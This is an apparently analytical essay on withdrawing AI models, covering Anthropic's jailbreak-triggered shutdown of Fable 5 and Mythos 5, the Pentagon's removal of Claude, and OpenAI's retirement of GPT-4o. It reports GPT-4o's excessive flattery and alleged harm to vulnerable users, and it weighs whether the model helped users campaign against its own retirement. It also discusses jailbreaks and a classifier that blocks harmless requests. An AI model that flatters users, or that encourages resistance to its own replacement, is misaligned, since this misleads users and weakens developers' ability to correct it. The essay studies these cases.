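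The comparison matters because H, in the rule p × H > C, should include only the harm that removing the product would prevent. Suppose that attackers using a jailbroken Fable 5 would do $100 million of damage a year, and that without it they would do $95 million with other models. Withdrawing Fable 5 would then prevent only $5 million of damage. Withdrawing this one model made sense if Sacks was right that the jailbreak gave people capabilities no other public model had. If Anthropic was right, only a class withdrawal would have helped, and it would have had to include a Chinese model. Jassy had told Bessent that the cyber capabilities of all the leading models worried him. Yet according to Rozenshtein, the government reportedly had no plans to put the same controls on comparable models. OpenAI did, however, limit the first release of its next model, GPT-5.6, to government-approved partners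 at the administration's request.

Anthropic's test shows that weaker models can find the flaws the Amazon researchers happened to find, but not that the same technique would have failed to draw out something more dangerous on harder code. The blogger thezvi, in *The Once And Future Fable #3*, proposed an experiment that would settle this. Someone would use the jailbroken Fable 5 to attack real, unpatched code containing a flaw that Mythos can exploit but Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 cannot, without knowing where the flaw is. The result would then be compared with attempts using the other two models. Anthropic said that the technique had exposed no capabilities unique to Mythos, but it did not describe an experiment like this one.

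Mishcon de Reya's *Who pulls the plug* (2026) raises a different objection, that Anthropic had advertised the model as exceptionally dangerous and then argued that the jailbreak enabled nothing other models couldn't do. The two claims are compatible, since the first is about the model without its safeguards and the second is about what one technique got past them. But the law firm is right that they are awkward to make together, and Anthropic had a strong commercial interest in the second because it was preparing to sell shares to the public. On the published evidence, Anthropic has the better case about this particular jailbreak, because it named the models it had tested and reported what they did, while the government published no technical evidence.

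### The fix and its cost

Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks the ones that look dangerous. The company says the classifier stops the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time. That figure applies only to that technique, and Anthropic expects people to find more jailbreaks. When the classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, the user gets a notice and Opus 4.8 answers instead.

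The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic gave no figure for this, but the number could be large even if the error rate is small. Suppose that 100 out of a million coding requests use the jailbreak, and that the classifier catches 99 percent of them but also wrongly blocks 1 percent of the rest. It would stop 99 attacks and about 10,000 legitimate requests. (Everything here except the 99 percent is invented for illustration.)

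Anthropic accepts some of these false alarms as a safety margin. It sets its classifiers to block requests that are probably harmless, so that a jailbreak that gets slightly past them reaches mostly harmless material. It says this happened in the Amazon case. It also says that researchers at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre examined the old and new safeguards and considered both extraordinarily strong. That opinion of the old safeguards would make the shutdown hard to explain, but the only public source for it is Anthropic, writing after the two sides had settled.

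Nobody outside the talks can tell how much the classifier contributed to the model's return. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to new models, quick notice of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. When Mythos 5 partly returned, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reported that it was unclear what the company had needed to do to satisfy officials. By contrast, the FAA's conditions for ending the 737 MAX grounding were public.

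Anthropic has since begun drafting a common scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies. It would score how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. A regulator could use the scale as a standard of evidence. But the first criterion would have favoured Anthropic in June, so it would be better if someone other than the AI companies had the final say on scores.

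### Milder steps than a shutdown

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) describes what the provider of a hosted model can do when the model proves dangerous after release. It sorts the options into five groups, and Anthropic and the government used three of them in June 2026.

| Step | What the provider can do | Use in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| User restrictions | Block certain users, or admit only approved ones | The order barred foreign nationals; approved organisations got Mythos 5 back first |
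| Frequency limits | Cap the number of requests, users or applications | None reported |
| Capability restrictions | Filter answers, shorten the model's working memory, limit its autonomy | The new classifier on Fable 5 |
| Use restrictions | Prohibit high-stakes uses, limit access to other software | None reported |
| Shutdown | Withdraw the model, cut the power, delete it, or bar its return until an independent review | Anthropic withdrew both models for all users |

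The government started with a user restriction, one of the milder steps, but Anthropic lacked the means to apply it, so the restriction became a shutdown. O'Brien and colleagues recommend preparing the tools for such measures before an emergency, and note that some restrictions depend on checking customers' identities. With a register of its users' citizenship, Anthropic could have kept Fable 5 running for Americans. But it would also have had to collect identity documents from a very large number of people, which is a heavy burden for a power that a government might rarely use.

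Milder steps can also fail for technical reasons. In one scenario that O'Brien and colleagues imagine, a company facing a wave of jailbreaks considers limiting its model to approved customers, but shuts it down completely because attackers could break into their accounts.

They also doubt that companies will take the stronger steps on their own, because a company that withdraws a model loses money and may lose customers to less careful rivals. They suggest that regulation, industry standards or financial incentives may be needed. All of their proposals assume that the provider controls access, and they consider access restrictions largely unenforceable for open-weight models.

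### What users lost

The error message Willison's script received told him to use Opus 4.8, and all of Anthropic's other models kept working. Someone chatting with Claude lost one option on a menu. Companies that had built Fable 5 into their software had more to do. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned them to expect interruptions and advised them to find every internal tool, sales platform or coding system that called either model. The law firm added that they might need to check a replacement model against their testing procedures, promises to customers and industry rules before switching to it.

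Organisations that used Mythos 5 for defence had no equal substitute, because Anthropic offered nothing else as good at finding software flaws. Axios reported that the loss weakened American allies' cyber capabilities. The European Union had obtained access to Mythos only that month, after weeks of negotiation. According to Hindustan Times, European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the shutdown reinforced Europe's need for "technological sovereignty". India is the second-largest market for Claude's consumer service, with about 6 percent of worldwide use, much of it for writing software. The founder of Soket AI, an Indian AI company, called the shutdown proof that India should invest heavily in its own models, and the head of another, Gnani.ai, predicted that it would speed up such efforts elsewhere.

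These reactions were mostly about what might happen in a future shutdown. Fable 5 was three days old when it was switched off, and its users had been working without it on 8 June, so few companies could have rebuilt an important process around it. O'Brien and colleagues made the same point about Galactica and about Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft withdrew after 16 hours. They worried that companies would become less willing to withdraw a model once many other products relied on it. The June shutdown is good evidence of how quickly a provider can switch off a hosted model, but very weak evidence of what would happen if hospitals or banks had used that model for two years.

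### Italy's block of ChatGPT

Italy had taken a similar step on 1 April 2023, when its data protection authority blocked ChatGPT, then four months old. The authority saw no legal basis for OpenAI's mass collection of personal data to train the model. It lifted the block in late April, after OpenAI responded to its concerns.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, measured how Italy's ChatGPT block affected programmers' productivity. They followed more than 36,000 users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, and compared Italians with Austrians, French and Spaniards over the four working days before the block and the four after it. They found no significant effect on overall output, but the daily chance that an Italian user closed an "issue", a reported bug or task, fell by about half a percentage point from an average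 of 1.4 percent. Less experienced users became more productive, if anything, and were about 10 percent more likely to produce something on each of the first two working days of the block. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT had been distracting these users or giving them code with errors they were slow to detect.

*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), an earlier version of the study, had a much more alarming result. It found that the output of Italian programmers fell by about half for two working days. It covered about 8,000 users and counted software releases, which are rare events, and the larger study has since replaced it. Neither version measures the loss of all AI help, because GitHub's coding assistant Copilot, Claude and Google's Bard still worked in Italy.

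Many Italians also seem to have got around the block. On the first working day, Google searches about virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country, rose by 52 points on a 100-point scale. Use of hidden entry points to Tor, a network that conceals where a user is connecting from, rose by nearly a tenth over the week. These methods worked because OpenAI was still offering ChatGPT elsewhere. A VPN would not have given anyone access to Fable 5, because Anthropic was not offering it in any country after 9:59 p.m. on 12 June.

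## A model built into an organisation's work: the Pentagon's removal of Claude

In February 2026 the US government ordered the Pentagon to stop using Claude within six months because of a contract dispute. Nobody had shown that the model was defective. The Pentagon wanted the right to put Claude to "all lawful uses", but Anthropic would not drop its restrictions on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In response, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, designated the company a supply-chain risk, a legal label that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier. The government's lawyers later conceded that Claude was no riskier to national security than any other "black box" AI model, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

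The order removed one company's models from one customer and left rival models available, so it resembles a single-model withdrawal much more than a class withdrawal. The case is useful because the Pentagon had used Claude since 2024 and made it part of its daily work, whereas Fable 5 was too new for many users to depend on. The Pentagon's head can also give orders to everyone in it and threaten contractors with losing their contracts, so few organisations are better placed to remove a product on schedule.

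### From February to October

Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept his terms, and the company refused the day before. On the afternoon of the 27th, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave departments that needed time to phase it out, including the Pentagon, six months. Hegseth announced the designation a little over an hour later. The United States and Israel attacked Iran the next day, and American forces used Claude in the attack, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's Claude AI being used in Iran war by U.S. military*.

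Hegseth formally designated Anthropic in a written determination on 3 March, the date the appeals court used in an order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Anthropic received the notice on 4 March, according to its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026). Some news reports date the designation to 5 March because the Pentagon made a public statement that day (Fortune, 2026).

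The Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, then told commanders to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* dates her memo to 6 March, while the California court dates it to 5 March, so the deadline fell on 1 or 2 September. The memo covered systems for nuclear weapons, missile defence and cyber warfare. Contractors had the same 180 days to stop using Anthropic's products in their Pentagon work.

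Hegseth had relied on two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts. On 27 August the California court set aside one designation, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The statute behind that designation covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product to deny its function, and the majority held that the person need not have a bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought Congress had not meant the law to cover a contractor that openly enforces its own terms of use.

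The majority also worried about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations, as quoted in Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026) reports that the government opposed the request in November.

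On Monday 5 October the Pentagon told the BBC, in response to a question, that it "has ceased the use of Anthropic products". This was 220 days after Hegseth's order and about a month after the deadline in Davies's memo. The BBC, whose report MyJoyOnline carried as *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, could not establish the reason for the delay.

### The jobs Claude did

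Claude was the first advanced AI model on the Pentagon's classified networks, and in March it was still the only one there. Staff and contractors used it for data queries, software development and automated workflows, according to a Reuters report in Military Times. *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026) cites the Wall Street Journal on its use for targeting and battle simulations. The BBC's sources say it was also used to write short briefs for senior officials.

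| Function | What Claude did | What its removal involved |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence analysis | Summarised reports, found patterns, helped write one-page briefs | Getting another model approved for classified networks, and learning its typical mistakes |
| Targeting and planning | Picked out possible targets, simulated battles | Changing the model inside Maven, the military's main intelligence platform, and rebuilding parts of the software |
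| Data queries | Searched large datasets | Doing some of the searches by hand until another tool was ready |
| Coding | Wrote software through Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool | Moving developers to other tools |
| Automated workflows | Ran chains of tasks that staff had set up | Rebuilding the workflows and AI agents for a different model |

Analysts use Maven (the Maven Smart System), a platform made by the defence company Palantir, to organise satellite images, drone footage and other data. The BBC's sources said the data then went to Claude and other language models for tasks such as identifying targets. Mark Montgomery, a retired admiral, told CBS News that the military was processing about a thousand potential targets a day in the Iran war, and that AI was doing work that used to take days. Sending that work back to human analysts during the war would have greatly slowed the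 processing of targets.

Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University, said in Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* that the military used Claude more like a chatbot than a free-roaming agent, and that the model had no connection to weapons. A model that acted with less supervision would probably have been harder to remove, because people would have had to take over its decisions as well as its paperwork.

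### No switch at Anthropic

The Pentagon itself had to remove Claude, because Anthropic could not have switched it off there the way it switched off Fable 5. Anthropic's role ended when it handed a model to the department or to a contractor. The California court found it undisputed that Anthropic could not "access, alter, or shut down" a model after that. Anthropic also could not see what staff asked Claude.

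This fact also weakened the government's case. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic, had warned in a memo that the company might disable Claude in the middle of a military operation. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the government later dropped the claim that Anthropic could alter a deployed model. The appeals court relied instead on Anthropic's control over future versions, because the Pentagon could not keep using models "trapped in amber".

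So a customer like this one can keep using old versions after the supplier stops delivering new ones. An installed model does not wear out, or expire like a pill. It only falls further behind its competitors, which a satisfied user may not mind for years.

### Finding, rebuilding, recertifying

The Pentagon first had to find out where Claude was being used, so it ordered its contractors to assess and report how far they relied on Anthropic's products. Some cases were easy to identify, such as a chatbot on an official list of approved software, but others depended on what counted as use. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, government lawyers told the California court that the designation before it would not stop a contractor from using Claude under an ordinary licence to write software for a Pentagon system. Code that Claude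 had already written could also stay, so removing Claude left much of what people had made with it in place.

A list of approved uses also omits unapproved ones. In October, WIRED reported an allegation that an Accenture contractor had connected a personal Claude Code account to an unclassified Pentagon network, where it ran for about two months and appeared to send login details to an outside website. Accenture says an independent investigation found the allegations without merit, according to IBTimes UK's *Accenture Contractor Allegedly Linked Personal Claude AI Agent to Pentagon System*. If the allegation is true, an order to remove Claude from official systems would not have removed that copy, because the people carrying out the order did not know it existed.

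Once staff had found a use of Claude, replacing the model was quick, but reworking what people had built around it was harder. A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that it was "simple to swap out the models". But Maven contained prompts and workflows that developers had made with Claude Code, and one of Reuters' sources said that Palantir would have to rebuild parts of the software. A prompt that works reliably with one model may work less well with another, so someone has to test each prompt again.

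The replacement then needed security approval. Joe Saunders, head of the government contractor RunSafe Security, told Reuters that certifying a new system to replace an existing one could take 12 to 18 months. Another contractor said recertification could take months. Kahn called software changes at the Pentagon "excruciating" and said even installing Microsoft Office took months.

Users also had to adjust. Different models make different mistakes, and Claude's regular users had learned which of its answers to check. Kahn worried that they would keep checking for Claude's mistakes while the new model made others. This risk is highest just after a change of model, and the Pentagon made its change during a war.

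Meanwhile, some of the work slowed. An official told Reuters that staff were using Microsoft Excel for some of the data searches that Claude had done. They could do this because they still knew how to do the work without AI, a skill that may fade the longer people leave a task to AI.

### Exemptions and delay

Davies's memo allowed exceptions for "mission-critical activities" for which "no viable alternative exists". Only she could grant them, and the unit asking for one had to submit a plan for reducing the risk.

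Omitting such a clause from the order would have been reckless, since switching off a tool that soldiers rely on could get people killed. But the clause keeps a product in use where people depend on it most. This matters little in a dispute with a supplier. If the model itself were dangerous, though, the exempt uses could easily include those where a failure would do the most harm, such as missile defence. An exemption policy would then need to weigh the danger of each use as well as the lack of an alternative, and Davies's requirement of a risk plan only partly does that.

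Some staff delayed replacing Claude. A Pentagon technologist told Reuters that colleagues were "slow-rolling" the replacement because they were still building workflows with Claude. The chief information officer of another federal agency planned to do the same, betting that the government and Anthropic would settle before the deadline. Contractors wondered whether to switch fully to a rival or remove Claude in a way that would let them restore it quickly. One official said people were complying because "no one wants to end their career over this", and called the change wasteful.

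The delay came partly from stubbornness, but the leadership was also sending mixed signals. On 4 March, a day after the designation, Michael emailed Anthropic's chief executive about the contract and said "we are very close here". In April, according to news reports cited by the California court, the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, began deploying Anthropic's new Mythos model. As the deadline passed in early September, a senior Pentagon official still had to reaffirm the ban despite comments by the commerce secretary (Curi, 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*).

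Staff might comply faster if they believed a model was dangerous, just as a pilot who thinks an aircraft might crash needs little persuading not to fly it. But many of the dangers people fear from advanced AI would not be visible to someone whose own copy works well every day. That person would have much the same reasons to delay as the Pentagon's developers did.

### Why other agencies were faster

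Several civilian agencies removed Claude within hours or days. On 27 February the General Services Administration announced that it was immediately suspending all Anthropic models on its shared AI service, and the government's personnel office blocked access for its staff. The Treasury had removed the models by the end of the following week. The California court's order lists similar steps at the Department of Veterans Affairs, the Securities and Exchange Commission and elsewhere.

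Some defence companies also moved quickly. Within days, an investor in defence start-ups said that ten of his firm's companies had backed off from using Claude for defence work and were replacing it, according to Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic*. The Marine Corps said on 20 March that it would not use Claude as part of Maven, according to Rozouvan and Barton's *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*.

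All of these organisations were removing the same company's product, in the same month and for the same reason, so the difference in speed must come mostly from how they used it. An agency that offers Claude as one of several chatbots can remove it from the list of options. The Pentagon's classified networks had no other model available, and other software there depended on Claude. Michael later said the Pentagon had been wrong to rely on one model.

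### Two forecasts

Hegseth had promised "a seamless transition to a better and more patriotic service" within six months, but Saunders's estimate of 12 to 18 months for recertification implied that the Pentagon would miss that deadline by at least half a year. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other vendors to choose from. The idea behind such optimism is that chatbots all take written instructions and return text, so a workflow designed for one should need only small changes to work with another.

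Two weeks before the order, an official told Axios that Claude would be hard to replace quickly because rival companies were "just behind" in specialised government uses (*Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*, 2026). In mid-March the Pentagon's head of AI said it would take more than a month just to start moving away from the Anthropic products in use against Iran, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). In June, three months into the phase-out, the department was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI for its classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

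In September, Michael estimated that about 90 percent of the move was complete (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He said that all of the Maven work had moved "months ago" and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. He also said that the transition had "been great", and that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found xAI's Grok far faster than either.

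The BBC's sources, however, said that Claude was still in use in the last week of September for research, analysis, intelligence gathering and operations against Iran. Several of them described it as embedded in Maven. Both accounts may be true, because Michael had allowed for a remaining tenth and the BBC did not say that the use in that final week was inside Maven. Nobody outside the department can check either account, and Michael's percentage could refer to systems, users or tasks. If staff moved the easy uses first, the last tenth may have been the hardest to move.

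It is also unclear whether the Pentagon stopped using Claude entirely. The October statement was categorical, and the department repeated it to MeriTalk (*DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI After Court Upholds Supply Chain Risk*). But when a CNBC interviewer asked Michael on 20 November whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all, his answer left room for other uses. It began, "Not for sort of war activities, not for our supply chain activities," according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

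If the October statement is accurate, both forecasts were wrong. The Pentagon finished in a little over seven months, well short of Saunders's 12 to 18 months, perhaps because it rushed the approvals or because one approval of a new model covered many uses. But the transition was not seamless. It ran past its deadline, and some staff went back to spreadsheets. Kahn saw the time it took as proof that such tools are "not just plug and play".

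It is harder to judge whether the replacements were as good. Michael had an obvious interest in saying they were. In March a contractor had told Reuters that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question, but the models had changed by September. One official told Vincent that work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes at home with a personal Claude subscription. But the official blamed the difference on restrictions on the government's unclassified AI platform, such as not being able to build agents or connect the AI to an inbox. Claude might have been just as slow under those restrictions.

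The case also provides little evidence about the effects of suddenly losing a model. The Pentagon kept using Claude while it prepared the replacements, so its analysts always had a model to use. The government could accept this overlap because it was worried about the supplier's terms. If it had believed that Claude itself was likely to cause a disaster, using it for seven more months would have prolonged the danger.

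### How removal time grows with the number of uses

A simple model can show why a product with many uses takes longer to remove than a product with one. Suppose that people use an AI model for n functions, that the replacement needs a separate review for each function, that each review takes t months, and that there are enough reviewers for k reviews at a time. The time until the last function has moved is

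T = t × (n/k, rounded up)

In this example, each review takes three months and five reviews run at a time. Each function keeps using the old model until its review is finished. The last column gives the total months of continued use across all functions, so two functions that wait three months each count as six months.

| Functions | Rounds of review | Months until the last one moves | Total months of continued use |
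|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 1 | 3 | 15 |
| 20 | 4 | 12 | 150 |
| 100 | 20 | 60 | 3,150 |

Up to five functions, the removal takes no longer than it would for one. After that the functions have to queue. With 20 functions the removal takes four times as long as with one, and the total months of continued use are 50 times as high, because there are more functions and most of them also wait longer. Meeting a six-month deadline for 20 functions would take twice as many reviewers. (All of these numbers are invented, and the Pentagon's real ones are not public.)

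A drug with one use would be on the first line at worst, and it usually does better because a substitute is already on the market. When Merck withdrew Vioxx, naproxen was already approved, and thousands of doctors could change their patients' prescriptions at the same time.

An organisation can avoid the continued use by switching the old model off everywhere on the first day, but the queue remains. In the example with 20 functions, the 150 months of continued use become 150 months in which people do the work by hand or not at all. In the rule p × H > C, an immediate shutdown therefore raises the cost C, while a slow phase-out leaves part of the harm H in place. This is one way the Collingridge dilemma applies to AI, because each new use people find for a model makes the queue longer.

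The model overestimates the wait when one review can cover several functions. If a single approval of a new AI model was enough for all of Maven's workflows, Maven counts as one function, however many people use it. Reviewers can also reduce the harm during the wait by starting with the most dangerous functions, even if the last function is switched over no sooner. They can shorten each review too, but this risks approving a replacement with faults of its own.

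### What adoption figures can show

People who think advanced AI will soon be impossible to withdraw often point to how many people use it. In McKinsey's 2025 global survey, 88 percent of respondents said their organisations regularly used AI in at least one business function. A Pew survey in early 2025 found that 34 percent of American adults had ever used ChatGPT, about twice the share in 2023. Both figures have very likely risen since.

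These figures show how many people would notice if AI disappeared, but they are a poor measure of dependence. McKinsey's survey counts a company as a user whether it runs its whole customer service on AI or has a few marketing staff draft slogans with it. Nearly two-thirds of respondents said their organisations had not yet begun to scale AI across the business. Pew's figure includes people who tried ChatGPT once. The Treasury and the Pentagon would both have counted as users of Claude in February 2026, but the Treasury removed it in about a week and the Pentagon took seven months.

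The figures can also miss dependence. Someone who has never opened a chatbot may have an insurer that uses one to process claims, or a bank whose software developers can no longer work at their usual speed without one. Most surveys cover AI in general, so they don't separate dependence on a particular model from dependence on having any model of that kind. A company that could switch from Claude to ChatGPT in an afternoon would barely be affected by a single-model withdrawal, but a class withdrawal could stop its work.

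A better measure would list the functions a model performs in an organisation and record, for each one, what people would do if the model were gone tomorrow and how long a replacement would take to approve. Few organisations have a reason to draw up such a list before they need it. On 2 March, the Department of Health and Human Services told its staff to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives", three days after Trump ordered them to stop using Claude.

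## Users who defended a product: the retirement of GPT-4o

Some Pentagon staff were slow to replace Claude because they had built their work around it. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, many people objected because they were emotionally attached to it. OpenAI restored the model within days and retired it six months later. No regulator had ordered either removal, and OpenAI did not say that the model was too dangerous to keep, so the case falls outside a strict definition of withdrawal. But people could resist the removal of a dangerous model for the same reasons.

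### Removed, restored, retired

GPT-4o came out in May 2024 and was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, according to Wu's *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026). On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and retired GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT. During the launch demonstration, OpenAI had GPT-4o write its own eulogy. According to the release notes, which Willison (2025) quotes, ChatGPT would move old conversations to the closest GPT-5 equivalent.

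When OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, took questions on Reddit about the launch, complaints quickly filled the thread (Ticong, 2025, *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations*). Heidelberg University's *Your 5 is Not My 4o* reports that OpenAI restored GPT-4o on 9 August for subscribers on two of its paid plans. Three days later OpenAI gave all paying users access by default, and Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users*. He soon admitted that OpenAI had "totally screwed up" the launch (Roytburg, 2025).

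In late September the head of ChatGPT confirmed that the service could switch sensitive or emotional conversations to another model, regardless of which model the user had picked. Subscribers who had regained access to GPT-4o could still lose it in the conversations where they valued it most.

OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January 2026 that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said it had restored the model because some subscribers needed more time to move their work and preferred GPT-4o's warmth. It also said that newer models now had better personalities and more ways to adjust their tone, and that only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Campaigners called the decision a "calculated breach of trust", partly because they did not consider 15 days plenty of notice (#keep4o Community, 2026).

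The 0.1 percent figure probably understates the share of people who preferred the model, because OpenAI had restored it only for paying users and did not say whether the total included free users. If it did, and if one user in twenty paid (an invented figure), then 2 percent of the users who could choose GPT-4o were doing so, which is still a small minority.

### What the protesters wrote

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) covers 1,482 English-language posts on X that used the hashtag #keep4o between 6 and 14 August 2025. Two researchers read every post and marked it for ten themes, such as companionship and productivity. About 13 percent expressed what Lai calls instrumental dependency, mainly reliance on the model for work, and about 27 percent expressed emotional attachment. These figures include the 6.3 percent that expressed both.

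One person described GPT-4o as a partner in a creative business and its sudden loss as a huge blow. Another had named the chatbot Rui and wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." The second complaint is harder for a company to deal with, because a business can test another model on its usual tasks, but no other model can replace Rui for a user who thinks only GPT-4o can be him.

The percentages are approximate. The two researchers agreed on 95 percent of their decisions, but high agreement is easier to reach when most themes are rare. A measure that corrects for chance agreement averaged only about 0.51, where 1 is perfect. Lai also lists one-sided emotional bonds under instrumental dependency in the codebook but treats them as attachment in the results, so some of the 13 percent may have been about affection rather than work. The posts came from only 381 accounts, and the ten most active wrote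 28 percent of them.

Wu's study is much larger, covering 61,846 original posts with the same hashtag, in 38 languages, from August 2025 to March 2026. Wu sorted them with GPT-4o mini, a smaller version of the retired model. About 22,900 posts gave an explicit reason for keeping GPT-4o or opposing changes to it, and each could count towards up to two categories.

| Reason | Share of posts that gave a reason |
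|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship | 36.7% |
| The model's style and the quality of its answers | 30.6% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29.2% |
| No equivalent alternative | 28.2% |
| Wider social or ethical concerns | 25.2% |
| Help with particular tasks, and a shared history of working together | 11.4% |

Both studies found attachment more often than reliance on the model for particular tasks, but their percentages are not directly comparable because Lai counted all posts, while Wu's table covers only those that gave a reason. Wu has checked the coding of reasons on just 200 posts, using one human coder and five AI models, and has not yet checked the other categories this way. In May 2026, three months before the date of Wu's paper, the campaign's *On the impact of removal, the failure of replacements* (#Keep4o Community, 2026) cited an analysis of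 61,846 posts. Wu may have shared the results with the campaigners or had some other connection to them.

People who post under #keep4o have already taken a side, so we can't tell from either study how ordinary users felt. The volume of protest was also a poor guide to how many people still used the model. Wu found that posting peaked around the retirement in February, when, by OpenAI's figure, almost everyone had moved to newer models.

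*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) suggests reading the protest as grief over a lost attachment rather than a rational assessment of lost capability. This fits many of the posts, but it is unfair to people who had spent months learning how to get good work out of GPT-4o. The Pentagon's developers had a similar complaint, which few would attribute to grief.

Lai also found that 27.7 percent of posts that mentioned losing the choice of model used the language of rights, compared with 14.9 percent of other posts. Lai suggests that being forced to switch turned private disappointment into collective protest. The figures are consistent with this but can't establish it, because someone who writes about losing a choice is already close to writing about a right to choose.

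Lai proposes that companies soften such transitions by offering optional access to old models or ways to carry parts of a relationship over to a new one. Optional access would have suited GPT-4o, which OpenAI was retiring for ordinary product reasons, but not a model that was too dangerous to use, because the people most attached to that model would be the ones who kept using it.

### Did GPT-4o help write its own defence?

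Some users probably asked GPT-4o to help them write appeals, since many people use ChatGPT for letters and posts, but the published evidence is weak. TBPN Digest's *OpenAI's GPT-4o deprecation triggers user revolt* (2025), an automated news summary, reported in November that OpenAI staff were receiving threatening messages and that many of the complaints looked AI-generated. A few days earlier, an OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" had written that GPT-4o was "insufficiently aligned" and that he hoped it would die soon. *The alignment problem is upstream of the model*, an online essay, claims that users sent death threats in the model's own words. The essay relies on Lopez's *The Rise of Parasitic AI* for evidence of such behaviour.

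Lopez recorded 115 cases on Reddit of people posting on behalf of an AI character they believed they had awakened. Most had begun with GPT-4o. The users published long manifestos about the character's consciousness, and later wrote comments jointly with it. Lopez judged from the style that the AI had written nearly all of this text, but found few transcripts of the conversations behind it. Readers of Lopez's essay disagreed about whether the impulse came from the model or from the people. The cases are reasonable evidence that some users publish AI-written arguments for AI rights, but much weaker evidence about how many of the appeals to restore GPT-4o came from the model.

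In a heartfelt post on OpenAI's forum, *OpenAI is taking GPT-4o away from me despite promising they wouldn't*, a user politely asked for GPT-4o to return as an option. The user did not say whether a chatbot had helped with the wording, and readers have no reliable way to find out.

OpenAI could better assess GPT-4o's role in the appeals to keep it by counting, in its own chat records, how often users asked the model to help with an appeal and how often it proposed one unprompted. The second count matters more, because the model drafts letters for any user who asks. A model trained to please will also usually support whatever its user wants, including a campaign to keep it. It can do this without planning to preserve itself, and none of this evidence shows that GPT-4o had such a plan.

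### Flattery and alleged harm

The strongest evidence of a fault in GPT-4o comes from OpenAI. In April 2025 the company released an update that made the model excessively flattering. One user made up a story about diverting a runaway trolley into some cows to save a toaster, and GPT-4o approved, according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*. Some testers already had doubts about the update. OpenAI returned to an earlier version within days, before people had much time to get used to the new one.

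OpenAI explained that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" (quoted in Willison, 2025). People tend to rate a reply highly when it agrees with them, so training a model on those ratings can make the model agree too readily and can also make people fonder of it. A company that trains on approval may therefore produce a model that its users will defend, without anyone intending it.

The rollback fixed one version of GPT-4o, but OpenAI later acknowledged that the model had sometimes fallen short in recognising signs of delusion or emotional dependency. It also presented less "emotional reliance" as one of GPT-5's improvements. These admissions concern the model's behaviour and do not establish how many people it harmed.

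At least eight lawsuits allege that the model's tone may have influenced psychologically vulnerable people, according to razomua.media's *Over 22,000 signatures to keep GPT‑4o*. The plaintiffs would have to connect a particular person's crisis to the conversations, which is difficult when the person was already unwell. Researchers could compare crisis rates among users of different models, much as they compared heart attack rates among users of different painkillers. But they would have to account for the possibility that lonely or distressed people were more likely to choose GPT-4o.

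The benefits are just as hard to measure. One protester wrote that GPT-4o had saved them from anxiety and depression. If that is true of many users, then C, the loss from removal in the rule p × H > C, is much larger. But a user could sincerely credit the model with a recovery that would have happened anyway.

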